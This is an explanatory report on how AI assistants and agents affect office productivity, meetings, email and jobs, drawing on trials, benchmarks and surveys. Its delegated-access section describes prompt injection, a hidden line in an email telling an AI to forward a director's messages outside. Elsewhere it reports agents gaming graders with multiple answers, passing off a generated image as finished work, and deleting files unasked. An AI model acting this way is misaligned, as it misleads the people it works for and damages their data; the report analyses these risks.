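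Scheduling a meeting depends on other people agreeing to a time, and a better model doesn't change that. Suppose five people need a new time for a meeting, and each is free in half of the week's 80 half-hour slots. If their free times are unrelated, about one slot in 32 suits everyone, so the assistant has two or three to choose from. If each person is free only a quarter of the time, about one slot in 1,000 suits everyone, and the week probably has none. An agent that can see all five calendars will find this out in seconds, but somebody still has to give up another appointment.

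### Email in the Microsoft trial

The best workplace evidence is about email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that Microsoft ran with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms during the first year after it released Copilot. Each firm put some of its licences into a lottery and recruited at least twice as many staff as licences. The lottery gave Copilot to 3,684 people and left 3,453 without it. For six months, software logs recorded how long both groups spent on email, documents and meetings.

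Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week in Outlook. In the latest version of the paper, 80% of the people offered Copilot used it, and in the second half of the trial these users spent about two fewer hours a week on email. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports this as a 17% cut. It reports an average cut of 1.4 hours, or 12%, among everyone offered the tool, whether or not they used it. Two hours a week is about 24 minutes a day, close to the 26 minutes that UK officials estimated they saved across all their tasks.

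The May 2025 version reported a much larger time saving for users. People offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, nearly the same reduction as in the latest version, but those who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%.

The difference comes mainly from who counts as a user. In the May version, dividing the effect of being offered the tool by the effect on users gives 1.3 ÷ 3.6, so the offer made about 36% of workers regular users. The same calculation for the latest version gives 1.4 ÷ 2, or about 70%. This is a little below the 80% who used Copilot, perhaps because "two hours" is rounded or because some people who lost the lottery got Copilot anyway.

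For every 100 people offered Copilot, the May version attributes 130 saved hours to 36 users, or 3.6 hours each, and the latest version attributes 140 to about 70 users, or about 2 hours each. The 3.6 hours is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If another 44 of the 100 used Copilot occasionally and saved half an hour each, they would account for 22 of the 130 hours, leaving 3 hours for each regular user. The choice of version makes little difference to a finance director, because the average saving per licence is 1.3 hours in the May version and 1.4 in the latest.

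Users saved time without neglecting their mail. In the May version of the paper, regular users replied to about 14 email threads a week, the same as everyone else, and about as quickly. They dealt with their email in fewer sittings and did less of it outside working hours. In the latest version, Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the quantity or mix of people's tasks.

Microsoft sells Copilot, but the trial assigned it by lottery and measured time from logs, which makes the result more trustworthy than a survey of users. The logs count only time in Outlook, so they miss time spent reading Copilot's summaries elsewhere. The trial measured people handling their own email. An assistant who answers for a director has to write in the director's voice and know what the director would agree to, so she might save less time.

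### Why meetings took as long as before

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a first analysis covering 56 of the firms, found that people in the trial used Copilot most often to summarise meetings. But their meeting time did not fall. Before the trial, people spent 5.2 hours a week in Teams meetings, and access to Copilot increased that by an estimated 5 minutes or so. The margin of error rules out an average drop of more than about a minute a week.

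Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. Copilot may have made meetings more useful, so that people did more in them, such as outlining a document together, and used up whatever time they had saved. Or meetings may have stayed the same because nobody can change one alone. They favour the second. If people had started to use meetings differently, the kinds of meetings they attended should have shifted, but time in recurring meetings hardly changed. People with Copilot did join late or leave early more often, which they could do without asking anyone, but only by half a percentage point.

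Suppose eight council managers meet for an hour a week. If one of them reads Copilot's summary instead of attending, only she saves an hour. Cutting the meeting to 30 minutes would save four hours in total, but all eight would have to accept the change.

If the problem is coordination, teams in which more people have Copilot should change more. Dillon et al. tested this and found no clear difference. However, even in the half of the sample whose close colleagues had the most licences, only 37% of those colleagues had one, which may be too few to change how a team meets.

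Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner, out of an average of 12, while documents they wrote alone took as long as before. The three days are elapsed time, not hours of work. This result fits the coordination explanation less well. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text.

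### Agents that change the mailbox

People in the Microsoft trial decided what to send, whereas an agent can send the reply itself. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested agents on an imaginary mailbox with 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. Each agent received 206 requests, such as making a set of project folders and filing the right messages in each, and had 46 tools for reading and changing the mailbox. Software checked the final state of the mailbox and the agent's answer, and a language model marked what the software could not check.

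The best agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and completed 33.5% of the requests. Its results varied a great deal by type of task:

| Type of task | Requests | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Organising folders | 9 | 8 |
| Setting up mail filters | 10 | 8 |
| Sending or changing messages | 15 | 11 |
| Finding and reading messages | 39 | 14 |
| Work with many linked steps | 17 | 3 |
| Changing the calendar | 12 | 2 |
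| Reading the calendar | 12 | 1 |

About 99.7% of the agent's individual commands ran without an error, but a command can run properly and still pick the wrong message or leave the job half done. One agent that had to sort unread mail in a fixed order issued 29 commands, made the same three folders twice, and reached its step limit while still fetching messages. GPT-5 failed 71 of the 206 requests without using any tool.

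Success rates also fell as requests involved more kinds of record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37.7% of requests that involved one kind, such as messages, and 16.7% of those that involved three. Much of an executive assistant's work involves several kinds, such as rearranging a director's day after her train is cancelled.

Flaws in the test caused some of the failures. The calendar tool dropped fractions of an hour, so a half-hour meeting could be recorded incorrectly, which makes the low calendar scores weak evidence. Agents that moved a message still saw it in its old place when they checked. Another 54 requests required tools the agents lacked or access to someone else's mailbox, but excluding them lowered the best score to 28.3%. Each model ran only once. The newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so current agents would probably do better.

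### Longer office tasks

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks. The researchers work at Mercor, which sells tests and training data to AI developers. They had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 client projects, each over 5 to 10 days, and keep the emails, chat messages, calendars and files that the projects produced. Agents received 480 tasks set in those projects, most of which would take a professional an hour or two. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist. In January 2026 the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks.

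Every agent tried every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks on all eight tries, failed 63.3% on all eight, and had mixed results on the remaining 23.3%. The tasks with mixed results are awkward to delegate, because the agent may fail a task it has passed before.

Mercor revised the test in September. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that models had been raising their scores by giving several answers where only one was right. This is like an assistant booking two hotels because she isn't sure which one the director prefers. The new version marks such answers as wrong, and the newest models mostly avoid them.

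The revised tasks also depend more on the client's or employer's preferences, which Mercor put in emails, spreadsheets and documents, as an office would. Agents knew they might have to search for these. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, though both scored much better when they did. But if a director keeps Wednesday lunchtimes free to visit her father and has never written that down, no search will find the reason, and an agent will probably fill the empty hour in her calendar.

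Scores have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with 68.6%, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. Some of the rise from 24% comes from clearer tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon still fails about one task in six. Consistency is improving too, but the most consistent model in September, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 56.3% of tasks on all four tries.

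An 82% pass rate is still weak evidence that AI can do an executive assistant's work. The agents had mail and calendar programs but mainly used them to look things up, and none had to persuade anyone to move a meeting. In the original version, 422 of the 480 tasks asked only for a written answer, and the rest asked for a file.

Agents do much worse on whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) covers 240 paid projects from 23 fields and counts a project as automated if human reviewers find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Agents automated less than 3% of the projects at the index's launch. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Most of the projects involve design, video, architecture and similar work, so the percentage is little evidence of how well agents can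 do an executive assistant's work.

One of the failures could happen in any office, though. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and handed in a good-looking picture from an image generator. Similarly, an agent can write "your travel is all arranged" even if the hotel hasn't confirmed.

The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge in place of human reviewers, and it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with the reviewers' 6.3%. AI also marks part of EmailBench and all of APEX-Agents, which is a reason for caution about both. Vidgen and colleagues checked their judge against people, though, and found that it agreed on 98.5% of checklist items, which are short and specific.

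Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. An assistant's job is especially far from self-contained. In EmailBench, an agent gets one request and cannot ask what the user meant, and no colleague turns down the new time or later changes his mind. The Microsoft trial took place in real offices, but Copilot's users kept control of what they sent. A trial of the same size, with agents that answer mail and book meetings by themselves, would be needed to find out how much of an assistant's work they can take over.

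### The risks of delegated access

Delegated access lets one person or program use someone else's accounts. Executive assistants have long had it, and they make mistakes with it. An AI agent can make the same mistakes faster and repeat one across 200 messages before anyone checks.

An email to the wrong person is the simplest case. Suppose the director wants the restructuring plan sent to Sarah, and the council has three Sarahs. Her assistant knows which one she means, or asks. If an AI agent picks the wrong one, the email program reports no error, because the command was valid. Nobody can reliably recall an email once it has left the organisation.

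An agent can also commit the director to things. If it writes "yes, Thursday is fine" or "we'll fix the roof by Friday", the recipient will reasonably treat that as her promise. Models may lean towards agreeing. The five that AlDahoul and colleagues tested approved every request they received on its own, even for datasets that were not public, so an office should not assume that an agent will refuse when it ought to. AlDahoul and colleagues also cite research finding that people feel less responsible, and behave less honestly, when they delegate to a machine. A director who would be embarrassed to ask her assistant to invent a scheduling clash may find it easier to let an agent send the excuse.

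An AI agent can leak confidential material even when it writes to the right person. An agent with the director's access can read whatever she can, including staff grievances and contractors' prices. If she asks for a briefing to share with a contractor, the agent might include a rival's price because it is relevant, whereas a good human assistant would leave it out without being told.

Incoming mail is a danger too, because a language model reads the director's request and the emails as one stream of text and can mistake part of an email for an instruction. Someone could write to the council about a parking permit and add a line, in white text on a white background, that tells any AI system to forward the director's last ten messages to an outside address. A human reader would not see the line, and would ignore it if she did. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It works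 only if the agent reads mail from strangers, has access to something worth stealing and can send it out. An office can block the attack by removing any one of these conditions, but an assistant's job involves all three. For example, an agent that can only draft replies cannot forward the messages itself, but then somebody has to send every reply.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. No task in APEX-Agents called for deleting a file, but agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these, about one in 180 of its runs. At that rate, an agent doing 20 such jobs a day would delete a file unasked about once every nine working days. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 deleted no files, so the risk depends on the model. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

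Singh and colleagues recommend that live systems require proper authorisation, ask for confirmation before consequential actions, log what the agent does and allow recovery from mistakes. Of these, confirmation prevents the most harm but takes the most time. If the director checks 40 replies a day at 30 seconds each, she spends 100 minutes a week, most of the two hours that Copilot's users saved. If one reply in 500 would cause trouble, and she would catch it, checking is worthwhile only if the trouble would be worse for her than losing the 250 minutes it takes to check all 500.

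Asking for confirmation only when a mistake would be hard to undo takes less of the user's time than confirming every action. An agent could then file messages, draft replies and add provisional times to a calendar by itself, but wait for approval before it emails anyone outside the council, pays for something or deletes a file. Meeting invitations are harder to classify because they are quick to cancel, but the people invited may already have rearranged their day.

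## Do saved minutes become more output for the organisation?

A director who approves every email her AI agent writes can lose most of the time the agent saves her. A longer piece of work, or a whole office, can lose time savings in the same way, because AI that speeds up one step does not speed up the steps around it.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a housing officer takes 10 hours to write a detailed report on one housing estate, 4 of them spent drafting. With AI, the drafting takes 1 hour, but she needs an extra hour to check sentences she did not write, so the report takes 8 hours. In a 40-hour week she could finish five reports instead of four, a gain of 25%, even though drafting is four times as fast.

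Computer engineers use the same calculation for processors and call it Amdahl's law. With a term added for the extra checking, it is:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s + c)

Here p is the share of the time spent on the step AI speeds up (0.4), s is how many times faster that step becomes (4), and c is the extra work as a share of the original time (0.1). The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. If AI drafted instantly, it would rise only to 1.43, and removing the extra hour of checking would have the same effect.

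If checking took three extra hours instead of one, it would use up the whole saving. Some scientists interviewed for Anthropic's *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) said that checking had cancelled out the time they saved. The risk is greatest with complex work. Axios notes that AI gives the biggest productivity gains on complex tasks, which also need the most human oversight.

If four such officers work in one office, they write 16 reports a week in total without AI. The head of housing spends two hours reading each report before it goes to the committee, or 32 hours in all. With AI the officers write 20 reports a week, and each can truthfully report a gain of 25%. But the head of housing still has only 32 hours for reading, so the committee still receives 16 reports a week and her backlog grows by four.

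A better drafting tool would only make the pile of reports waiting for review grow faster. If the officers are allowed to review some of one another's reports, and spend 6.4 hours a week on this between them, the office can finish 19.2 reports a week, 20% more than before. But somebody has to decide that an officer's approval is good enough for the committee.

### Where the spare hours go

If the head of housing changes nothing, the officers will probably notice the pile and slow down. Sixteen reports now take them 128 hours instead of 160, so they have 32 hours a week to spare.

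Some workers keep the hours AI saves them for themselves. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives an example from Anthropic's interviews at client companies. An executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the 10 hours a week walking the dog. Output per hour actually worked has risen in that company, but its records still show the same paid hours and output.

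Staff have a reason to keep quiet about the time AI saves them, because most of the gains go to the company. According to Huxiu, of the AI uses that brought a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, and 1% gave them more rest.

People spend other spare hours on work that nobody had planned. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Like the officer's chart of repairs by street, such work is worth something, but usually less than the time it would have taken by hand.

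New work can also require maintenance. Huxiu describes a former airport operations manager who used AI to build software that tracks vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant who built a program to monitor filtration without knowing how to code. Somebody has to maintain these programs when their makers leave. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but dropped the idea after working out the cost.

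### Documents that colleagues have to repair

AI can also move work from the writer to the reader. Staff at the companies Anthropic interviewed spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that heavy users send to colleagues, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. A document that takes the sender a few seconds may take the recipient more than ten minutes to understand. If an AI-written email saves its author 20 minutes but takes each of 50 colleagues one minute longer to read, the company loses half an hour, even though the author's time diary would show a saving.

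Niederhoffer and colleagues, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, named this problem in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Harvard Business Review, September 2025). They defined workslop as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, about 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Those employees estimated that each incident took them nearly two hours to deal with.

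Niederhoffer and colleagues used the respondents' salaries to estimate that those hours cost $186 a month for each person affected. For a company of 10,000 people, 41% of whom receive workslop, that comes to about $9 million a year (10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12).

The technology writer David Gerard, a frequent critic of AI companies, liked the word but thought the study was bad. It has several weaknesses. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and they may have blamed AI for ordinary bad writing. The survey has no figure for how long people spent repairing one another's documents before 2022. It also asked about bad AI documents but not good ones, which may save the reader time. BetterUp sells training in how to work better, so it benefits if employers worry about the problem.

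Even at face value, the $9 million loss amounts to roughly half an hour a week per employee. At $35 an hour, the monthly loss of $186 for each recipient of workslop equals about 5.3 hours of work, and 59% of employees received none. In the Microsoft trial, Copilot saved 1.4 hours a week on email for each person offered it, so workslop on this scale would cancel about a third of that saving. The two figures come from different workers and different years, but they suggest that workslop reduces the gains from AI without eliminating them.

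### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic uses AI more heavily than almost any other company. Its October 2026 study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), draws on personnel records, logs of AI use, calendars, staff surveys, measures of output and 17 long interviews. As agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools.

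It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from AI. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters then added much more code, and the company deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer who adopted them when starting a big project would have written more code that month anyway.

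Sales are an even weaker test, because a salesperson whose product is in heavy demand closes more deals with or without an agent. Anthropic tripled in size over the year, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Anthropic concedes that more code does not mean better code or better business results, as the Chinese news site Phoenix notes in *Anthropic报告* (2026). Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon afterwards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

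The study's evidence on bottlenecks is more convincing, partly because it is less useful as advertising for the product. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent was waiting for a person during about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions. On that basis, doubling the model's speed would shorten such a session by only 10%, while halving the person's response time would shorten it by 40%.

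People answer slowly because they have so much to read. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute (reported in Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). Marketing staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43, which is more than a working week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

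Nobody reads all of the output, so staff spend more of their time deciding what to look at. The share of Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer compared the agents to small children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. One solution staff tried was an agent that sorts the other agents' requests.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of that comes from the company's growth, but technical staff who manage nobody also spent 16% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes this as a sign that people now spend more time coordinating and deciding while agents do the repetitive work. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, it makes little difference that agents spend 80% of their time waiting.

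The study also describes what people did with the time they saved. A product design team that used to write short pieces of text for the website handed that work to AI and moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude. An administrative assistant built an agent to manage schedules and sort email, and said her team was turning to coordination and planning. In 2026, employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change department in a given month than in 2025. A company that triples in size has other jobs for people to move to, but an organisation with a fixed budget, such as a council, may not.

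### What other companies report

Anthropic's interviews at client companies cover more ordinary employers, including manufacturers, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. The researchers held 66 interviews at 58 companies, chosen for variety, so the results do not represent the economy (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Anthropic described the underlying approach as shifting people's jobs towards tasks that AI cannot yet do (quoted in Cawley, 2026, *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs*).

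Reorganising also has drawbacks for staff. Cawley reports that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. According to Huxiu, some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to immediately ask people why their efficiency had dropped. Workers who expect that question are more likely to hide the time they save, which makes that time harder for the company to use.

Larger surveys suggest that most companies have not yet turned individual savings into profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating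 profit, about the same share as a year before.

If firms converted all the time AI saves into lower costs, their profits would rise noticeably. Suppose a firm has sales of £100 million and costs of £90 million, of which £50 million is pay. AI saves its staff 2% of their time, which is worth £1 million in pay. Converting all of that into lower costs would raise profit by 10%, from £10 million to £11 million. Converting a tenth of it would raise profit by 1%, and the price of the AI licences might cancel that gain. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that the running costs of AI were already limiting how much they used it.

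The 37% is a share of respondents, not companies, and is based on their opinions. A marketing manager may not know how AI has affected the profits of a firm with 20,000 staff. Respondents also had to judge how much of a change in profit was due to AI, which even a finance director would find hard.

McKinsey argues that firms need to redesign how they work. About 6% of survey respondents were "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and called its effect significant. Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents, according to McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*. A year earlier, 55% of high performers had done so (Estrada, 2026, *The companies getting the most from AI*).

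Of every 100 respondents, about 4.5 are high performers who redesigned their workflows, and 23.5 redesigned them without becoming high performers. So only about one in six of those who redesigned got the large gain, compared with one in 50 of those who did not. The comparison cannot show that redesign caused the gain, since firms that make money from AI have more reason and more cash to reorganise around it. McKinsey also earns fees for helping companies to reorganise.

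Economists have asked executives similar questions and received even less positive answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, February 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Most of the agents now on sale did not exist during the period the survey covered, so its next round will be more informative.

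### Do the gains arrive late?

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a useful technology could show little effect at first because firms must first invest in things that go with it, such as training, new procedures and reorganised data. Accounts mostly omit these investments because nobody sells them. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the investments raise output.

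For example, an office of eight people might work 320 hours a week and write 32 reports at 10 hours each. AI cuts a report to 8 hours, but the staff spend 64 hours a week rewriting templates, tidying their files and agreeing on who checks what. The remaining 256 hours are enough for 32 reports, so measured productivity does not change. Six months later the reorganisation is finished and a report takes 6 hours, so the office writes about 53 a week. Its productivity appears to jump by two-thirds, although part of the gain comes from the reorganising done while output was flat. If that work had taken more than 64 hours a week, output would have fallen first and risen later, which gives the curve its J shape.

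Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computers. They estimated that US productivity in 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it counted the hidden investments that went with hardware and software. Their argument is also relevant to short trials of AI. The Department for Business and Trade's Copilot pilot found no robust evidence of a productivity gain, but it lasted about three months, and few offices could reorganise in that time.

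People can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result by saying the gains are still to come. It becomes testable if somebody says beforehand which firms should gain and by when. Among firms that spent the same on AI, those that reorganised most should do worse at first and better later. Firms that only bought licences should see neither the early decline nor the later improvement. If the reorganised firms are no further ahead after three or four years, delay does not explain the missing gains, and the time savings are probably being lost permanently.

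An experiment would be better still. Researchers could give the same AI tool to 200 offices and pay for help with reorganising in 100 of them, chosen at random. They would have to count the hours spent on reorganising and follow the offices for several years. Ideally, they would also measure finished work, such as cases closed, as well as the time spent on each task.

Evidence from factories fits the J-curve so far. McElheran, Yang and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI for production lost productivity and profit in the short run, but those that had adopted it before 2017 grew more strongly over time. The later growth was measured only among firms that survived, so it overstates the gains if AI pushed some struggling adopters out of business. These factories also used AI for jobs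 such as running machines, which require different changes from office tasks like writing reports.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Estimates for a whole economy combine the savings on many tasks. In January 2026 Anthropic published one based on a million Claude conversations from November 2025. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the task would take a person alone and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, people using AI completed tasks requiring a high school education 9 times as fast and tasks requiring a college degree 12 times as fast. Anthropic then weighted the logarithm of each task's speed-up by that task's share of wages, added the results, and assumed that the economy would take ten years to realise the gain.

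On this basis, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. After ten years, output per hour would be almost 20% higher than without AI.

Accounting for AI's errors lowers the estimate. Claude judged that it had succeeded at about 66% of the college-level tasks in chat. Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by the success rate for that task, which cut the estimate to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for companies that connect their own software to Claude.

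It falls again if people must do a job's tasks together. The estimate of 1.8 assumes that more of one task can make up fairly well for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the tasks AI does not speed up hold back the rest. For the 10-hour report, before any extra checking, Anthropic's formula becomes:

Speed-up = (0.6 + 0.4 × 4^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

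| σ | Gain on the report | Extra growth a year, whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.7–0.9 points |
| 1 | 74% | 1.8 points |
| 1.5 | 88% | 2.2–2.6 points |

(When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 4^0.4.) The 43% gain is equivalent to cutting the time for the report from 10 hours to 7. The higher figures apply only if the officer can make up for less research by writing more. No committee would accept that, so 0.5 is the more believable value of σ for office reports. If σ is 0.5 and AI's errors are also counted, the economy-wide estimate falls to 0.8 points for chat and 0.6 for connected software.

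These figures assume that every saved hour goes into useful output, not into personal time or workslop. They also rely on Claude's guesses about how long tasks take, and a 12-fold speed-up is far above what timed trials have found. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, which used a much older model, people wrote about 1.7 times as fast with AI. The figures could also be too low, because models have improved a great deal since November 2025 and the calculation assumes no gain on tasks that rarely appeared in the sample.

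That last assumption affects the estimate more than either correction does. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. If it had counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, it would have estimated about 5 points a year instead of 1.8.

Economists outside AI companies have produced much lower figures. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over a decade. He expected firms to find AI worth using for about 4.6% of tasks and to save 14.4% of the cost of each, which multiply to 0.66%. The 4.6% now looks low, because by November 2025 people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. However, that count includes any task that enough people have tried, whether or not it saved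 them money.

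## Have office workers lost jobs or pay?

A time saving can leave an office with fewer staff or with more, because customers may buy more of something once it gets cheaper. Suppose a consultancy sells reports on housing estates to councils, and AI cuts the labour in each report by 20%. If labour is the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price also falls by 20%. The demand response is the percentage by which orders rise for each 1% fall in price. For 100 reports that used to take 100 weeks of labour, the results are:

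| Demand response | Reports ordered | Weeks of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 88 |
| 1.25 | 125 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 104 |

With a response of 0.5, the firm sells 10% more reports and needs 12% less labour. With a response of 1.5, it sells 30% more and needs 4% more labour. The firm needs the same amount of labour as before if the response is 1.25. Korinek and colleagues use a compounding formula, which gives a break-even of exactly 1, so for a response between 1 and 1.25 it is unclear whether the firm would need more or less labour.

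Most firms would find it harder to add jobs than in this example. If labour is only half of the consultancy's costs, the price falls by 10%, and even a response of 1.5 brings only 15% more orders, so the firm needs 8% less labour. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall at all. A council's own housing department has no price to cut, and its committee won't ask for more papers just because each one takes less time to write. Jobs could still appear in other trades, because customers may spend what they save on something else, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out.

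Pay can change separately from the number of jobs, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does an assistant's filing and minute-taking, the remaining work needs judgement. Fewer people can do that work, so the assistant's pay could rise. If AI instead lets anyone write a decent committee paper, more people can apply for a housing officer's job, and the officer's pay could fall even if the council hires more officers.

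### Clerks and call centres

A sudden effect of AI is hard to detect in clerical employment because the number of secretaries was already falling before ChatGPT. Suppose a region had 1,000 secretaries in 2022 and had been losing 20 a year. At that rate it would have 920 in 2026 even without AI. If it has 900, AI explains at most 20 of the 100 lost jobs.

The BLS expects office and administrative support employment to keep shrinking, but projects that total US employment will grow 3.1% from 2024 to 2034, after growing 13% in the previous decade, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine. Customer service is among the occupations the BLS expects to shrink. A decline in clerical jobs would affect women more than men, because more women do this work.

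Call centres have a clearer turning point. Their global employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such falls since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. It amounts to about 2% a year, which a call centre can reach by leaving some posts unfilled. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, a loss that job counts don't measure.

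Goldman Sachs economists also found that, since the second half of 2022, jobs have grown more slowly in industries more exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, as 이 (2026) reports in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도*. The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other things that slowed the same industries, such as software firms hiring too many people during the pandemic.

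*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a much larger fall. It argues that a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10, one handled by an AI agent will cost pennies, and the number of calls is more or less fixed, so the demand response in the table above is close to zero. That is probably a little too pessimistic, since a tenant who gives up after 40 minutes on hold would ring more often if someone answered at once. According to the post, the fall has been delayed because the technology is not yet good enough, and a few companies that dismissed their call centre staff soon rehired them.

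The main counterexample is the Philippines, where the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The industry association counted about 60,000 new workers that year. The industry includes IT and other business services as well as call centres, so call-centre employment could have fallen even as the total grew.

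AI may also be moving work to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software removes language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation on eBay increased exports by 17.5%. If Harrington is right, AI could cut call centre jobs in Ohio and add some in Manila, even while the worldwide total falls.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

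Employment totals don't show who uses AI, so they can't show whether the users' jobs changed. To find out, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed Danish workers at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks, customer support specialists and accountants. In the second round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of everyone's earnings, hours and occupation.

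Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, and other users earned about 4% more, but both gaps existed before the launch. A simple comparison in 2024 would have made it look as if AI had raised users' pay.

The gap did not change after the launch. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were all close to zero, and the margin of error rules out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and those who reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour is about 13% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so if employers had turned those savings into shorter hours or higher pay, the change would have appeared in the records.

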